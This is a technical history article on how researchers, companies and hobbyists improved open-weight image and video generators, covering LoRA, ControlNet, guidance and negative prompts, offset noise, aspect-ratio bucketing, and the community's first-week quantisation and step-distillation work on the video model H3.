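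NovelAI, a company that sells AI storytelling and image generation, had developed an alternative to LoRA that it called hypernetworks, small extra networks that alter values inside the model as it runs. In an October 2022 blog post, it reported that hypernetworks matched or beat fine-tuning in some cases, especially with few training pictures. Users of AUTOMATIC1111's interface trained hypernetworks too. But a hypernetwork adds computation whenever the model runs, while a LoRA adapter can be merged into the weights, and LoRA became the usual choice.

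Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues later extended the method with LyCORIS, an open-source library of LoRA variants for Stable Diffusion, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The group, affiliated with several universities and Apple, complained among other things that nobody evaluated these methods systematically.

Because adapter files are small, sharing sites could hold huge numbers of them. Civitai gives every file a number, which offers a rough idea of the scale. One adapter in Hugging Face's guide, made for a Stability AI model released in summer 2023, is number 118,556. If Civitai numbers its files in order, people had uploaded more than 100,000 by some point after the model's release. The number of adapters was lower, because the files include complete models and several versions of the same adapter, and their owners may have deleted some.

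DreamBooth and LoRA were both still in use in 2026. DreamBooth sets out what to train on, and LoRA is a way to store the result, so people can combine them. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a training guide that was online in August 2026, recommends the combination, although the image models it lists date from 2023. Users also make LoRA adapters for video models, including some that reduce the number of sampling steps.

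### Controlling the layout with ControlNet

DreamBooth and LoRA change what a model can draw, but neither gives much control over where things go. A stick figure can show the angle of a dancer's elbow much more easily than words can. Lvmin Zhang and two colleagues at Stanford University developed ControlNet, which lets Stable Diffusion take such drawings as input. They described the method in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023).

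Drawings paired with matching pictures are scarce. The largest collections for this kind of task have about 100,000 examples, while the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion was 50,000 times as large. Continuing to train the whole model on the small collection could make it lose much of what it had learned.

ControlNet gets round this by freezing the original network, so that its weights can't change, and training a copy of part of it. In Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues copied the 12 blocks of layers that take in the noisy picture and one block in the middle. The copy sees the drawing as well as the noisy picture, and its output is added to that of the frozen network. For one block, with $x$ as the ordinary input and $c$ as the drawing in numerical form, the calculation is

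$$y = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

Here $F(x;\Theta)$ is the frozen block with its original weights, and $\Theta_c$ are the weights of the copy. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are simple connecting layers whose weights all start at zero.

Because $Z_2$ multiplies everything by zero on the first training step, the copy adds nothing and the model still makes good pictures. Random starting weights would add noise to a network that already worked. When Zhang and colleagues tried them, the results dropped to about the level of a stripped-down version with no copy.

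A connection with a weight of zero can still learn. Suppose it multiplies its input $h$ by a weight $z$. If $z$ rises slightly, the output changes in proportion to $h$, which isn't zero because the copy is already a working network. Training can therefore adjust $z$ on the first step. The copy doesn't learn on that step, because multiplying by zero cancels any change in it, but it can learn once $z$ is no longer zero. LoRA's matrix of zeros works for the same reason.

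For several thousand training steps, the model makes good pictures that don't match the drawing. Then it suddenly starts to follow the drawing, usually before step 10,000.

Stability AI used more than 12 million training pictures and thousands of hours on data-centre chips to train a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that follows a depth map, a grey picture in which brightness shows distance. In the paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for the same job with 200,000 pictures in five days on one gaming graphics card. After some practice with examples, 12 people tried to tell which system had made each of 200 pictures. They were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

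That test was small and covered one kind of control, and the ControlNet relied on a base model whose training Stability AI had paid for. Still, it shows that people with a good base model can sometimes match a company's work at a tiny fraction of the cost. They also need the model's weights, because an API such as OpenAI's doesn't let them copy part of the network.

A trained ControlNet also works on other people's models. Zhang and colleagues used theirs, without retraining, with Comic Diffusion and Protogen, two models that users had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. They combined a pose with a depth map by simply adding the outputs of two ControlNets. They knew the hobbyists' work well enough to cite a guide to hypernetworks posted on the GitHub page for AUTOMATIC1111's interface.

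The Stanford group published trained ControlNets for edges, poses, scribbles and several other kinds of drawing. A programmer called Mikubill then wrote an extension that added them to AUTOMATIC1111's interface, so people could use them without writing code.

It is harder to say how widely people use ControlNet in 2026. The 2023 files work only with models that have the same internal layout as the one they were trained for, so they become less useful as people move to newer models. The method is more durable because anyone with a new model's weights can train a ControlNet for it.

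### Guidance and the negative prompt

Guidance, the calculation that pushes a picture towards the prompt, came from Google. Early versions needed a second network, a classifier that could recognise what a noisy picture showed, which limited users to the categories it knew. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans removed the need for the classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), the full account of work they first presented in 2021.

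Their idea was to train one network to do two jobs. During training, the software now and then replaces the caption with an empty one, perhaps for one picture in ten. The network therefore learns to estimate the noise both with a description and without one. When someone makes a picture, the software asks for both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

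*Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) expresses guidance as a scale $s$. Other papers use a weight $w = s - 1$, so the same picture can have a guidance of 8 in one paper and 7 in another.

Closed laboratories used guidance before the open community had a model to use it on. According to *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, OpenAI adopted it for GLIDE, a 2021 image model, and for DALL-E 2, and Google did so for Imagen. Stable Diffusion later used it too. Image models still used guidance in 2026, including the Princeton group's i1.

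A negative prompt replaces the empty caption with a description of what the user doesn't want. The software has to encode some text there anyway, so it encodes this description and uses the resulting estimate in place of $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$.

In this example with invented numbers, a single value in the compressed picture is now 1.40, the guidance scale is 7.5, and the sampler subtracts a fifth of the estimated noise at this step. For the prompt "a portrait", the network estimates the noise at 0.30.

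Suppose the other estimate is 0.20 with an empty caption. The combined estimate is then 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95, and the value falls to 1.40 − 0.19 = 1.21. If the user types "blurry" as the negative prompt and the other estimate becomes 0.10, the combined estimate rises to 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.60, and the value falls to 1.08 instead. The word "blurry" lowered the network's estimate by only 0.10, but guidance multiplied that change by 6.5 and reversed its direction. The same calculation applies to every other value in the picture at every sampling step.

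A negative prompt takes no extra time, because classifier-free guidance already requires the network to make a second estimate. But the negative prompt has no effect at a guidance scale of 1, a common setting with adapters that reduce the number of sampling steps.

Nobody seems to know for certain who first typed something into the empty slot. The change is so small that several people could have thought of it separately, and it didn't need a paper. People were using it within two months of Stable Diffusion's release. Rob (2022) wrote in *Rob's Novel AI Stable Diffusion Tips* on 15 October that NovelAI seemed to have changed how its service handled negative tags, but he couldn't tell whether this made them stronger or weaker.

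NovelAI also discussed the empty caption in its own post that month, because it had found a way to accept prompts three times as long as usual and had to lengthen the empty caption to match. It printed the guidance formula with the subtraction reversed, which would push the picture away from the prompt, but the error was presumably only in the post and not in the software.

People soon developed stock lists of things for image generators to avoid. An example in Hugging Face's guide includes "worst quality", "bad anatomy", "extra digit" and "fewer digits". Users copied such lists from each other, often without checking whether each item did anything.

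The inventors of a method also have to find good settings for it. Guidance amplifies the difference between two estimates. When Zhang and colleagues used a ControlNet without a text prompt, they had to decide which of these estimates should use the drawing. If both did, the estimates were identical and guidance had no effect. If only one did, guidance multiplied the drawing's whole effect and made it far too strong. They solved this by setting the strength of each connection according to the resolution of its block.

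### What Stability AI learned from outsiders

In July 2023, Stability AI described SDXL, a successor to Stable Diffusion with an image network about three times as large. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) cites outsiders for two parts of the training.

Stable Diffusion had trouble making very dark and very bright pictures, so a request for a moonless night tended to come out in medium tones. Nicholas Guttenberg of the research group Cross Labs explained why in a 2023 blog post and fixed the problem with offset noise, a change to one line of the training code.

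Training normally adds separate random noise to each of the 4,096 cells in Stable Diffusion's compressed picture. Some cells get brighter and others darker, so the changes nearly cancel out across the picture. If the noise in a single cell has a typical size of 1, the average typically changes by only 1/64, or about 0.016. The average brightness therefore remains detectable long after noise has covered the details, and the network learns to preserve it. A new picture starts from pure noise, whose average is close to medium grey, and the network keeps that average too.

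Guttenberg added a second random number, drawn once for the whole picture in each of the four values per cell:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{cell}} + 0.1\,\epsilon_{\text{picture}}$$

The typical change in the average rises more than sixfold, to about 0.1, so the network has to learn to correct brightness as well as detail.

Offset noise spread through several kinds of user. Weights & Biases' *Multi-Resolution Noise for Diffusion Model Training*, a report by the developer Johno Whitaker, quotes Guttenberg's request that people who train large models include "a little bit of offset noise" in their next big training run. Illuminati Diffusion, a fine-tuned model that used offset noise, was soon available. Whitaker extended the idea by adding noise at many scales, from single cells to the whole picture. He reported darker and lighter pictures after a few minutes of training, but called the result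 a proof of concept and left the hard work to people with more computing power.

According to RunPod's *Get Awesomer Outputs From Dreambooth With Offset Noise!*, a developer called TheLastBen added offset noise to a popular DreamBooth template as a switch. Users only had to turn it on and train for 10 to 20% more steps.

Stability AI used offset noise in the last stage of SDXL's training, at a strength of 0.05, within about six months of Guttenberg's post. SDXL works on a larger grid, where ordinary noise cancels out more completely, so half the strength has about the same relative effect. Podell and colleagues wrote that the model needed offset noise to make attractive pictures. They cited a ByteDance paper that traced the brightness problem to how developers schedule the noise. They hoped that a different training method would make such corrections unnecessary.

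Theoretical work on offset noise came after its practical use. Kutsuna (2024), in *Generalized Diffusion Model with Adjusted Offset Noise*, described it as an empirical fix whose theoretical basis nobody had properly explored, and worked out a version with a sounder basis. *One More Step* (2024) warned that offset noise can produce brightness levels that don't match the training pictures.

Not everyone who used noise offset had a particular reason for the strength they chose. In *Question regarding training (noise offset)*, KukaiN (2024) asked Cagliostro Research Lab, the developers of a fine-tuned model, why they had used a value of 0.0357. A team member replied that there was no particular reason, that the value had been the default in an early version of a training program, and that they were happy with the results.

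Stability AI also built on NovelAI's work. Developers had trained most image models on squares cropped from the middle of each picture, because a graphics card processes several pictures at once and they all have to be the same size. In NovelAI's example, cropping a picture of a knight in a crown removed the crown, but the caption still mentioned it. A model trained on such pictures learns to draw people without heads or feet, and swords that run out of the frame.

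NovelAI's solution was to sort pictures into "buckets" by shape. The software starts with a width of 256 pixels and finds the greatest height that keeps the picture within 1,024 pixels a side and 393,216 pixels in total. It then adds 64 pixels to the width and repeats the calculation, producing shapes that range from tall and narrow to short and wide. Every picture goes into the bucket with the closest proportions, and the graphics card takes all the pictures for one training step from the same bucket. Cropping usually removes less than 32 pixels. The software chooses buckets with more pictures more often, so that the small ones don't run out early and leave only common shapes for the end.

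NovelAI said that it had found no existing solution for training on images with different aspect ratios, so it grouped images of similar shape into buckets. Nine months later, Podell and colleagues called the practice common, cited NovelAI's post and used buckets in which each image had about a million pixels.

Stability AI trained SDXL with the crop position and original size of each picture as extra inputs. The crop input lets a user ask for an uncropped picture, which makes the model less likely to cut off a cat's head. The size input let the company train on small pictures without teaching the model to make everything blurry. Otherwise, it would have had to discard 39% of its training pictures. Outsiders would have struggled to develop either idea at this scale, since SDXL's first stage alone took 600,000 training steps with 2,048 pictures each.

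NovelAI was a company with paying customers, and Stability AI had given it Stable Diffusion before the public release, so it was not a typical outsider. It also borrowed ideas from others. One of its other changes, taking the text encoder's output from the second-to-last layer, came from Google's Imagen paper and from discussions on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group.

NovelAI later built its own third-generation model on SDXL's weights. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) reports about 75,000 hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips, more computing than SDXL had needed. The company still grouped its training images by shape, a method Stability AI had adopted from NovelAI for SDXL.

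### Who did which kind of work

The table sorts these contributions by kind of work.

| Technique | New method | Hardware work | Packaging | Settings and uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | Google, Boston University | ShivamShrirao | XavierXiao, JoePenna | Google, then users |
| LoRA | Microsoft | Simo Ryu | Ryu, Replicate, Hugging Face | Replicate and users |
| ControlNet | Stanford | Stanford | Mikubill | Stanford, then users |
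| Guidance | Google | Little needed | Developers of each model | Laboratories and users |
| Negative prompts | Unknown | None needed | NovelAI and others | Users |
| Offset noise | Guttenberg | None needed | TheLastBen | Users and Stability AI |
| Training on several shapes | NovelAI | None needed | NovelAI | NovelAI, Stability AI |

Some entries are debatable. XavierXiao's code still required some programming, so it counts as packaging only because people no longer had to write DreamBooth themselves. The negative prompt could count as a new method or as a clever use of an old one, but it is closer to a use because anyone who could edit the software could have tried it.

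The first column lists few hobbyists. Google and Microsoft developed three of the methods, and the others with known origins came from a university, a research group and a start-up. Individual programmers appear mostly under hardware work and packaging, where Google had little to gain from competing.

Having the weights did let people outside the large laboratories invent new methods. Guttenberg and the Stanford group each started from a model they couldn't have afforded to train, and found methods that Stability AI either adopted or had pursued at far greater expense. They had the same access to the model as hobbyists, but they also had research training.

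These techniques all caught on, so they make success look more common than it is. Many people worked on hypernetworks in 2022 before LoRA displaced them, and many other experiments must have disappeared without anyone writing them down.

These tools also depended on companies' willingness to publish. Google did not release Imagen's weights, but it explained DreamBooth in enough detail that an outside developer, XavierXiao, started reimplementing it within two weeks. If Google had kept the method secret too, Stable Diffusion users might have had to rely on Textual Inversion until someone else had the same idea.

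## What users added to one video model in its first week

By 2026, LoRA, quantisation and ComfyUI were familiar, so people could start improving a new open-weight model as soon as they had the files. H3, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is a good example of how much they could improve one in a week.

MiniMax launched H3 as a hosted service on 31 July 2026 and published the weights on 3 August, according to the technology site 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). The model makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound. One version works from text, optionally with a first and last frame, and the other also accepts reference pictures, videos and recordings.

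ComfyUI Wiki, a news and reference site about the program, recorded most of the releases that followed. Its dates are accurate to within about a day. For example, its *MiniMax H3 Community Quants* (2026) gives two different dates for the first user-made files, 3 August and the day after the weights came out.

| Released or reported | Addition | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Support in ComfyUI, with smaller files | The company behind ComfyUI |
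| 3 August | Quantised files for gaming cards | Abiray, realrebelai, lilcheaty |
| 5 August | Adapter for sampling in four steps | larryvrh |
| 5 August | Experimental 4-bit version | Kijai |
| 7 August | Another four-step adapter | Lightx2v and ModelTC |
| 8 August | Adapter for two or three steps | larryvrh |

### Sixteen partners with a head start

ComfyUI's developers almost certainly had MiniMax H3 before its weights came out, so their same-day support is little evidence of what outsiders can do in a day. 智东西 counted 16 partners whose products were ready for H3 when the weights came out, including the chipmakers Huawei, AMD and Intel, several cloud services, Hugging Face and ComfyUI. Rob and Rolland (2026), in *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI*, announced that the program had supported H3 since that morning. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support*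 (2026) lists four new nodes, six workflow templates and a set of converted files.

The other people in the table appear to have started from the public files. Most of them use pseudonyms, so it is hard to tell who is a hobbyist. Someone who can train an adapter for a model of this size within two days probably has access to data-centre hardware, and may well work in the field.

### Fitting H3 on a gaming card

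MiniMax says H3's main network has 33 billion parameters. Users who published modified copies gave more exact figures, 33.12 and 33.14 billion. Each parameter takes two bytes at the original precision, so the network occupies about 66.3 gigabytes. ComfyUI Wiki lists the same file at 61.7 gigabytes, evidently because it counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.

H3 also needs separate decoders for pictures and sound, and a text encoder, for which MiniMax used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Together the files total 123.6 gigabytes. ComfyUI's developers reduced this to 42.5 gigabytes by quantising the two big networks and replacing part of H3 with a table.

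Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number $q$. A group of weights shares a scale $s$, and the software recovers an approximate weight by multiplying:

$$q = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad w \approx s\,q$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.635 and another is 0.1234. With 8 bits, the whole numbers range from −127 to 127, so the scale is 0.005. The second weight becomes 25, which the software reads back as 0.125, an error of 0.0016. With 4 bits and a range of −7 to 7, the scale is about 0.091. The same weight becomes 1 and is read back as 0.091, so the error is about twenty times as large. Halving the file again therefore loses much more accuracy than halving it the first time, and developers of 4-bit formats put a lot of effort into choosing the groups and scales.

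The table replaces H3's modulation weights. A diffusion network has to know how much noise is left, since it should settle the composition early and the details late. In each of H3's 50 blocks, the modulation weights turn the noise level $t$ into numbers that scale and shift the block's working values $h$:

$$h' = (1 + \gamma(t))\,h + \beta(t)$$

About 13 billion of H3's parameters only calculate $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which depend on the noise level $t$, a single number between 0 and 1, and not on the prompt or the picture. Software can therefore calculate $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in advance for thousands of noise levels, store them, and leave the 13 billion weights on the disk. One user's version, *MiniMax-H3 Stock ComfyUI Quants* on Hugging Face, used 4,097 levels.

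ComfyUI's developers wrote that they had "found" this saving and that it didn't reduce quality. MiniMax gave the same tip in its model card (the description that comes with the weights), and explained that it had published the full set of weights so that people could train them further. ComfyUI's developers had the model early, so either side could have told the other. On the discussion site Hacker News, one commenter said the trick was well known for diffusion models and truly lossless. Another complained that people who make such modifications "just eyeball it".

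The first commenter is right in principle, since a fine enough table gives practically the same numbers as the original weights. Coding errors are still possible, so independent attempts are useful. multimodalart, in *MiniMax-H3, AdaLN-pruned*, compressed the modulation matrices instead of using a table and reported no visible change in the output. noctuashap, in *MiniMax-H3, rank-16 AdaLN*, got similar savings with matrices of rank 16, much as LoRA uses low-rank matrices to represent a change to a matrix. Peak memory fell from 88.3 to about 65 gibibytes (units of 2³⁰ bytes), small enough to fit on an 80-gigabyte data-centre card. "No visible change" is a looser standard than "lossless", but it is probably the one that matters to someone making clips.

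Most of the comments were about the table, but it accounts for only 13 of the 81 gigabytes that ComfyUI's developers saved if it is counted after quantisation, or 26 if counted before. Quantisation saved the rest, including about 36 gigabytes from the text encoder. Comfy-Org's download page, *MiniMax H3*, credits a user called cybermotaz with the 4-bit version that the company used to make its own.

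Users soon published versions beyond the official files. Abiray released a 4-bit network of about 11.3 gigabytes and a guide to matching files to graphics cards. Kijai's experimental version stored each weight in about 0.56 bytes and came to 12.5 gigabytes. It needed changes to ComfyUI itself. The program's developers had accepted them by 7 August, two days after the first report of his files, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 w4a8* (2026).

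Even a quantised model may not fit on the graphics card all at once, but it can still run with offloading, which keeps some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copies them to the card when needed. The text encoder finishes before sampling starts and the decoders aren't needed until the end, so they don't have to be on the card at the same time. The main network can also be copied in pieces. If the card has room for 11 of the network's 21 gigabytes and the connection carries 20 gigabytes a second, copying the other 10 adds half a second to every sampling step. That delay hardly matters for a video model, which may take many seconds to calculate a single step, but it would make a chatbot painfully slow, because a language model reads its weights again for each fragment of a word.

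Rob and Rolland wrote that these savings let H3 run on an RTX 3060, a modest gaming card from 2021. Their summary didn't include generation times, and a Hacker News commenter asked how long a 15-second clip would take. Running short of memory can slow generation greatly if the software handles it badly. One owner of an RTX 5090, then among the fastest gaming cards, complained that a five-second clip was only 35% done after half an hour. He then remembered that a language model was still loaded on the card. After he closed it, the clip "finished very fast".

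Apple's computers have plenty of memory but much less computing power for this work. In a second Hacker News thread, the owner of a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes reported waiting over an hour for a low-resolution, nine-second clip. Someone else ran the same settings on an RTX 5090 in two minutes. Another commenter advised switching from GGUF, a popular format for quantised files, to ComfyUI's 8-bit version. That was good advice for Nvidia cards, but it didn't work on a Mac because the underlying software lacked a function that the 8-bit files require.

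The thread was about a version of H3 that antirez, the creator of the Redis database, had written for Apple's chips. One user had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, install it on a Mac that had been taking an hour and a half to generate a 15-second clip, and measured an improvement of about 20%. Others reported generating clips in a few minutes on newer Macs.

### From twenty steps to four

On the day the weights came out, a Hacker News commenter predicted that "someone will make a distilled 4-8 step LoRA", and someone did two days later.

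A sampler needs many steps because the network's estimate is only good close to the point where the network made it. The sampler moves a little way in the estimated direction, then runs the network again to get a new estimate. With the simplest sampler, the total error is roughly proportional to the length of a step, so going from 20 steps to 4 makes the error about five times as large, and the pictures usually come out smeared or half-finished.

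Step distillation trains the model to take longer steps more accurately. In the simplest version, the original model (the teacher) takes five ordinary steps, and the new model (the student) learns to reach the same point in one. The student can be a LoRA adapter on top of the original network. But several clips may be reasonable from the same point, and a student trained to minimise its average error may produce a blurry mix of them. Other methods therefore train the student to produce clips that look as if they came from the teacher, even if they don't match any particular teacher clip.

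Larryvrh's first adapter, a file of about 744 megabytes, cut the number of steps H3 needed from about 20 to 4. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo LoRA* (2026) described it as an early prototype whose pictures were noticeably softer at four steps, and recommended six to eight. More training made the pictures sharper, but Larryvrh warned in *MiniMax-H3 Turbo LoRA* that it also caused plastic-looking skin and over-sharp grain, and paused the training to work on them. A fourth version, available by 8 August, ran in three steps. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo LoRA v4* (2026) described the plastic look as fully resolved and reported that some users had got usable clips in two steps.

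Nobody seems to have run a blind comparison of the adapter with the original model. The best test in the first week came from a user who had copied the adapter for a production system. In nyxia's *H3 LoRAs*, a five-second clip took 20 minutes 40 seconds at 50 steps on a data-centre card, and 4 minutes 24 seconds with the adapter at 7 steps. Nyxia judged the quality equal, apparently from one prompt. The network ran about an eighth as often with the adapter, but the clip was ready less than five times as fast. The adapter slowed each step by about 7%, and some of the work, such as decoding the finished clip, presumably takes the same time either way.

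These gains depend heavily on the number of steps used as the baseline. Larryvrh claimed the adapter gave a fivefold gain over 20 steps, while nyxia started from 50. Most home users would probably have chosen closer to 20.

Sound needed a separate fix because H3 removes noise from the picture and the soundtrack together but on different schedules, and ComfyUI's ordinary sampler used the picture's schedule for both. The error was small over 20 steps, but at four steps it ruined the audio. Larryvrh wrote a sampler that followed the correct schedule for each, and ComfyUI later added its own way of handling the two schedules.

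The lookup table also caused trouble for the adapter, which larryvrh had trained on the full model. The part that changed the modulation weights had nothing to attach to in ComfyUI's smaller files. Two other users, drbaph and QrusherZA, published converted adapters, and larryvrh later updated the software to handle both kinds of file. A user who downloaded the recommended model and adapter on 5 August could easily have found that they didn't work together.

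On 7 August, Lightx2v and ModelTC released their own four-step adapter, for clips with a fixed first or last frame. This was also an expert effort, since both teams write software for running large models. At the end of the month, the FastVideo project released a four-step version with even more institutional backing, made with Nuva Lab and a team at Nvidia. It was up to 14 times as fast as the original on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026).

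Part of FastH3's gain came from sparse attention. Attention is the calculation that compares each part of a clip with every other part. H3 divides a five-second clip at 1344 by 768 pixels into about 31,000 pieces, so one round of attention involves nearly a billion comparisons, and a clip three times as long needs nine times as many. Most of these comparisons contribute very little, so FastH3 skips 90% of them.

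MiniMax already knew that sparse attention would work in H3, because it had used it in the final stage of training. It left the code out of the first release and promised it for later. After reading the company's question session on Reddit, a Hacker News commenter wrote that MiniMax had said H3 could support sparse attention. The commenter began testing a version based on that answer, trying to rebuild what MiniMax had but hadn't yet released.

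Other users got smaller gains from software that already existed for other models. One switched on SageAttention, which does the comparisons at lower precision, and the time for a ten-second clip fell from 141 to 106 seconds. Adding EasyCache, which reuses earlier results when they have barely changed, cut the time to 71 seconds but damaged the picture. The user noticed that the damaged clip had the same composition as a full-quality clip made from the same starting noise. Someone could therefore make many quick drafts and render only the best one at full quality. This needed no new code, and people who make a lot of clips are well placed to discover this kind of thing.

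### Directing a clip with a written timetable

H3 responds to prompts that specify when events should happen. In one of MiniMax's examples, a starship captain watches a fleet from a window, and at 4.5 seconds the camera cuts to her face and shakes. Separate paragraphs of the prompt describe the sound effects and the music. MiniMax's hosted service expands a user's short prompt into a long one like this. The company didn't release that part of the system, but it published guides for people who wanted to write the long prompts themselves or build a replacement.

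*MiniMax H3*, a user-written guide to workflows on Hugging Face, recommends starting with the style, then listing actions in short timed beats, fixing the camera, and giving the sound its own timeline. It advises leaving at least 1.2 seconds before the first spoken line and including some background noise from the start. It also puts a special marker around dialogue to make a character speak the exact words. MiniMax had built such markers into the model, so the new information was mostly about timing.

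Willison (2026) tried H3 on 4 August without looking at the prompting guide, and later noted that it contained a lot of information on how to do what he had been attempting. Another user had language models on his own machine write the prompts, instead of MiniMax's hosted service, and was delighted with the results. Detailed prompts did not always work, though. Someone who checked ComfyUI's showcase clips against their prompts found that the clips did not match several instructions, including one for a violent sideways camera movement, where the clip had a plain cut instead.

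To make a film longer than 15 seconds, people have to join clips, and the obvious way is to use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that models tend to lose the "momentum" at the join. A single frame shows where a runner's leg is but not how fast it is moving. H3's other version accepts up to 15 seconds of reference video, so a user can instead supply the end of the previous clip, which shows the movement. MiniMax had intended something like this from the start. 雷峰网's *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*, a report on the launch, lists continuing an existing video among H3's functions, along with replacing people, backgrounds and dialogue.

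People can also use a video model to make still images and sounds. H3 can edit what is in a reference picture, and a user can keep one frame of the result as a still. Someone who needs the sound of a door or a crowd can keep the audio and discard the video. Both uses are rather wasteful, because MiniMax's specifications start at four seconds of video with sound. People with the weights can try shorter clips, though larryvrh had checked the adapter only between 5 and 15 seconds.

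MiniMax seems to have anticipated nearly every use of H3 that week. The company had documented timed prompts, continuation and the saving from modulation weights, and it had already trained the model for sparse attention. Users contributed quantised files for particular graphics cards, step-distilled adapters, fixes for the sound, and advice on settings. Most of this is hardware work and packaging. Larryvrh's two-clock sampler comes closest to a new method, but it also follows from how MiniMax designed the model.

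### Ten million downloads of an unusual model

By 13 August, Hugging Face showed 10,365,210 downloads in the past month for ComfyUI's H3 files. The number of users must be far smaller, because running the model takes several files, many people try more than one version, and rented computers often download the files again for each session. Comparatively few people published modifications of the model. An early copy of larryvrh's adapter page on Hugging Face lists it as one of nine adapters.

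H3 also had unusual advantages. It arrived at the top of a public ranking for video editing, 16 companies and projects had prepared for it, and MiniMax set up a page to promote what people built. A less impressive model might not get a four-step adapter for months, if at all.

It is also unclear whether users made a faster version before MiniMax did. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Max and H3 Max Turbo Join ComfyUI Partner Nodes* (2026) reported on 5 September, a month after larryvrh's first adapter, that the company had added a faster hosted version. But MiniMax could have had a fast version internally before it released H3. The dates show only that people with the weights could use a four-step version at home by 5 August.

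MiniMax had also distilled the public weights in another way, by training the model to give the guided result in one estimate instead of the usual two. This roughly halves the computation but leaves no separate slot for a negative prompt. It probably also makes the model harder to adapt, because ordinary fine-tuning can undo the built-in guidance.

In a Hugging Face thread titled *Any plans to release a non-distilled base model for training?*, a grateful user asked MiniMax for H3's weights from before distillation. The user wrote that many people were finding it extremely difficult to teach H3 new concepts. They could make the model smaller and faster themselves, but only MiniMax had the undistilled version.

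## What closed laboratories find first

A company that trains its own base model can change the captions, the training pictures and the kinds of input the network accepts. Several of the biggest improvements in image and video generators came from such changes. Closed laboratories were often the first to make them work well enough for ordinary customers, although the basic ideas were usually already public.

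### Longer captions for DALL-E 3

Early image models learned from pictures and text that developers collected from the web. A photo of a woman repairing a red bicycle next to two dogs might come with the caption "Summer sale now on". A network trained on millions of such pairs gets few examples that connect "two" or "next to" with anything in the picture.

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in DALL-E 3. The researchers trained a captioner, a network that describes pictures, and fine-tuned it to write long captions that covered the background, colours, style and any visible writing as well as the main subject. They then used it to write new captions for the training pictures.

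To measure the effect of captions, OpenAI trained several image models that differed only in the captions used. Each was trained for 500,000 steps on 2,048 pictures per step, or about a billion pictures, counting repeats. The best mixture was 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. The original captions helped keep the model from relying on quirks of the captioner's style. A model trained this way works best with long prompts, so OpenAI used its language model GPT-4 to expand customers' prompts. The captioner also produced false details, such as the species of a plant in a botanical drawing, and the image model learned those mistakes.

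OpenAI published this recipe and its tests, but not how it built and trained DALL-E 3 itself. The published details were enough for Stability AI to apply the recipe in 2024, when it used machine-written captions for half of Stable Diffusion 3's training and cited OpenAI's paper.

OpenAI's use of machine-written captions was influential, but it is less clear that OpenAI had the idea first. PixArt-α, an open-weight model, also relied on such captions, and its paper came out a few weeks before OpenAI's. Anime models had benefited even earlier from detailed tags that volunteers on image boards had added to the training pictures by hand. OpenAI was the first to put the idea into a product that millions of people used.

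### Editing a picture by asking

In November 2022, Tim Brooks and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edited pictures by following requests such as "turn him into a cyborg". They used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the instructions and Stable Diffusion to make the "before" and "after" pictures, which gave them more than 450,000 training examples. The results were impressive, but the model could change far too much of the picture or fail to pick out the object that the user had named.

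Reliable editing reached the public in March 2025, when Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that could edit pictures and, two weeks later, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, a language model that can also take in and produce pictures. OpenAI said that GPT-4o's image generation, unlike DALL-E, was autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece in sequence, much as a language model writes a sentence. The user's photo and the earlier conversation are part of the same sequence, so a request such as "make the coat green, but keep the face" refers to things the model already has in its input. OpenAI published examples and a safety document but did not describe how it trained the model.

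Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image followed in August 2025. People call it Nano Banana, after the code name Google used when testing it anonymously on a public voting site. Its main attraction was that a person or a pet stayed recognisable through a series of edits. Google published examples and prompting advice for Nano Banana, but it did not publish the architecture or training methods of Gemini 3 Pro, the model behind the later Nano Banana Pro.

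Nobody outside these companies knows exactly what made the difference. Training a model to edit images takes many pairs of pictures in which one thing changes and the rest stays the same. Video is a natural source of such pairs because it shows the same person from many angles. Google may have used videos from YouTube, which it owns, but this is a guess.

The lead over open-weight models was short. The German company Black Forest Labs published the weights of an editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], and a paper on its method in June 2025, three months after GPT-4o's image generation and two months before Nano Banana. Kontext's successor, FLUX.2, can take up to ten reference images, according to a University of Virginia guide.

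### Sound, and fifteen references at once

Until 2025, people who wanted sound usually made a silent clip and then ran a separate program, such as the open-source MMAudio, to generate a soundtrack that fit the finished frames. This works well for footsteps but badly for speech, because the actor's lip movements are already fixed and the program has to find words that match them.

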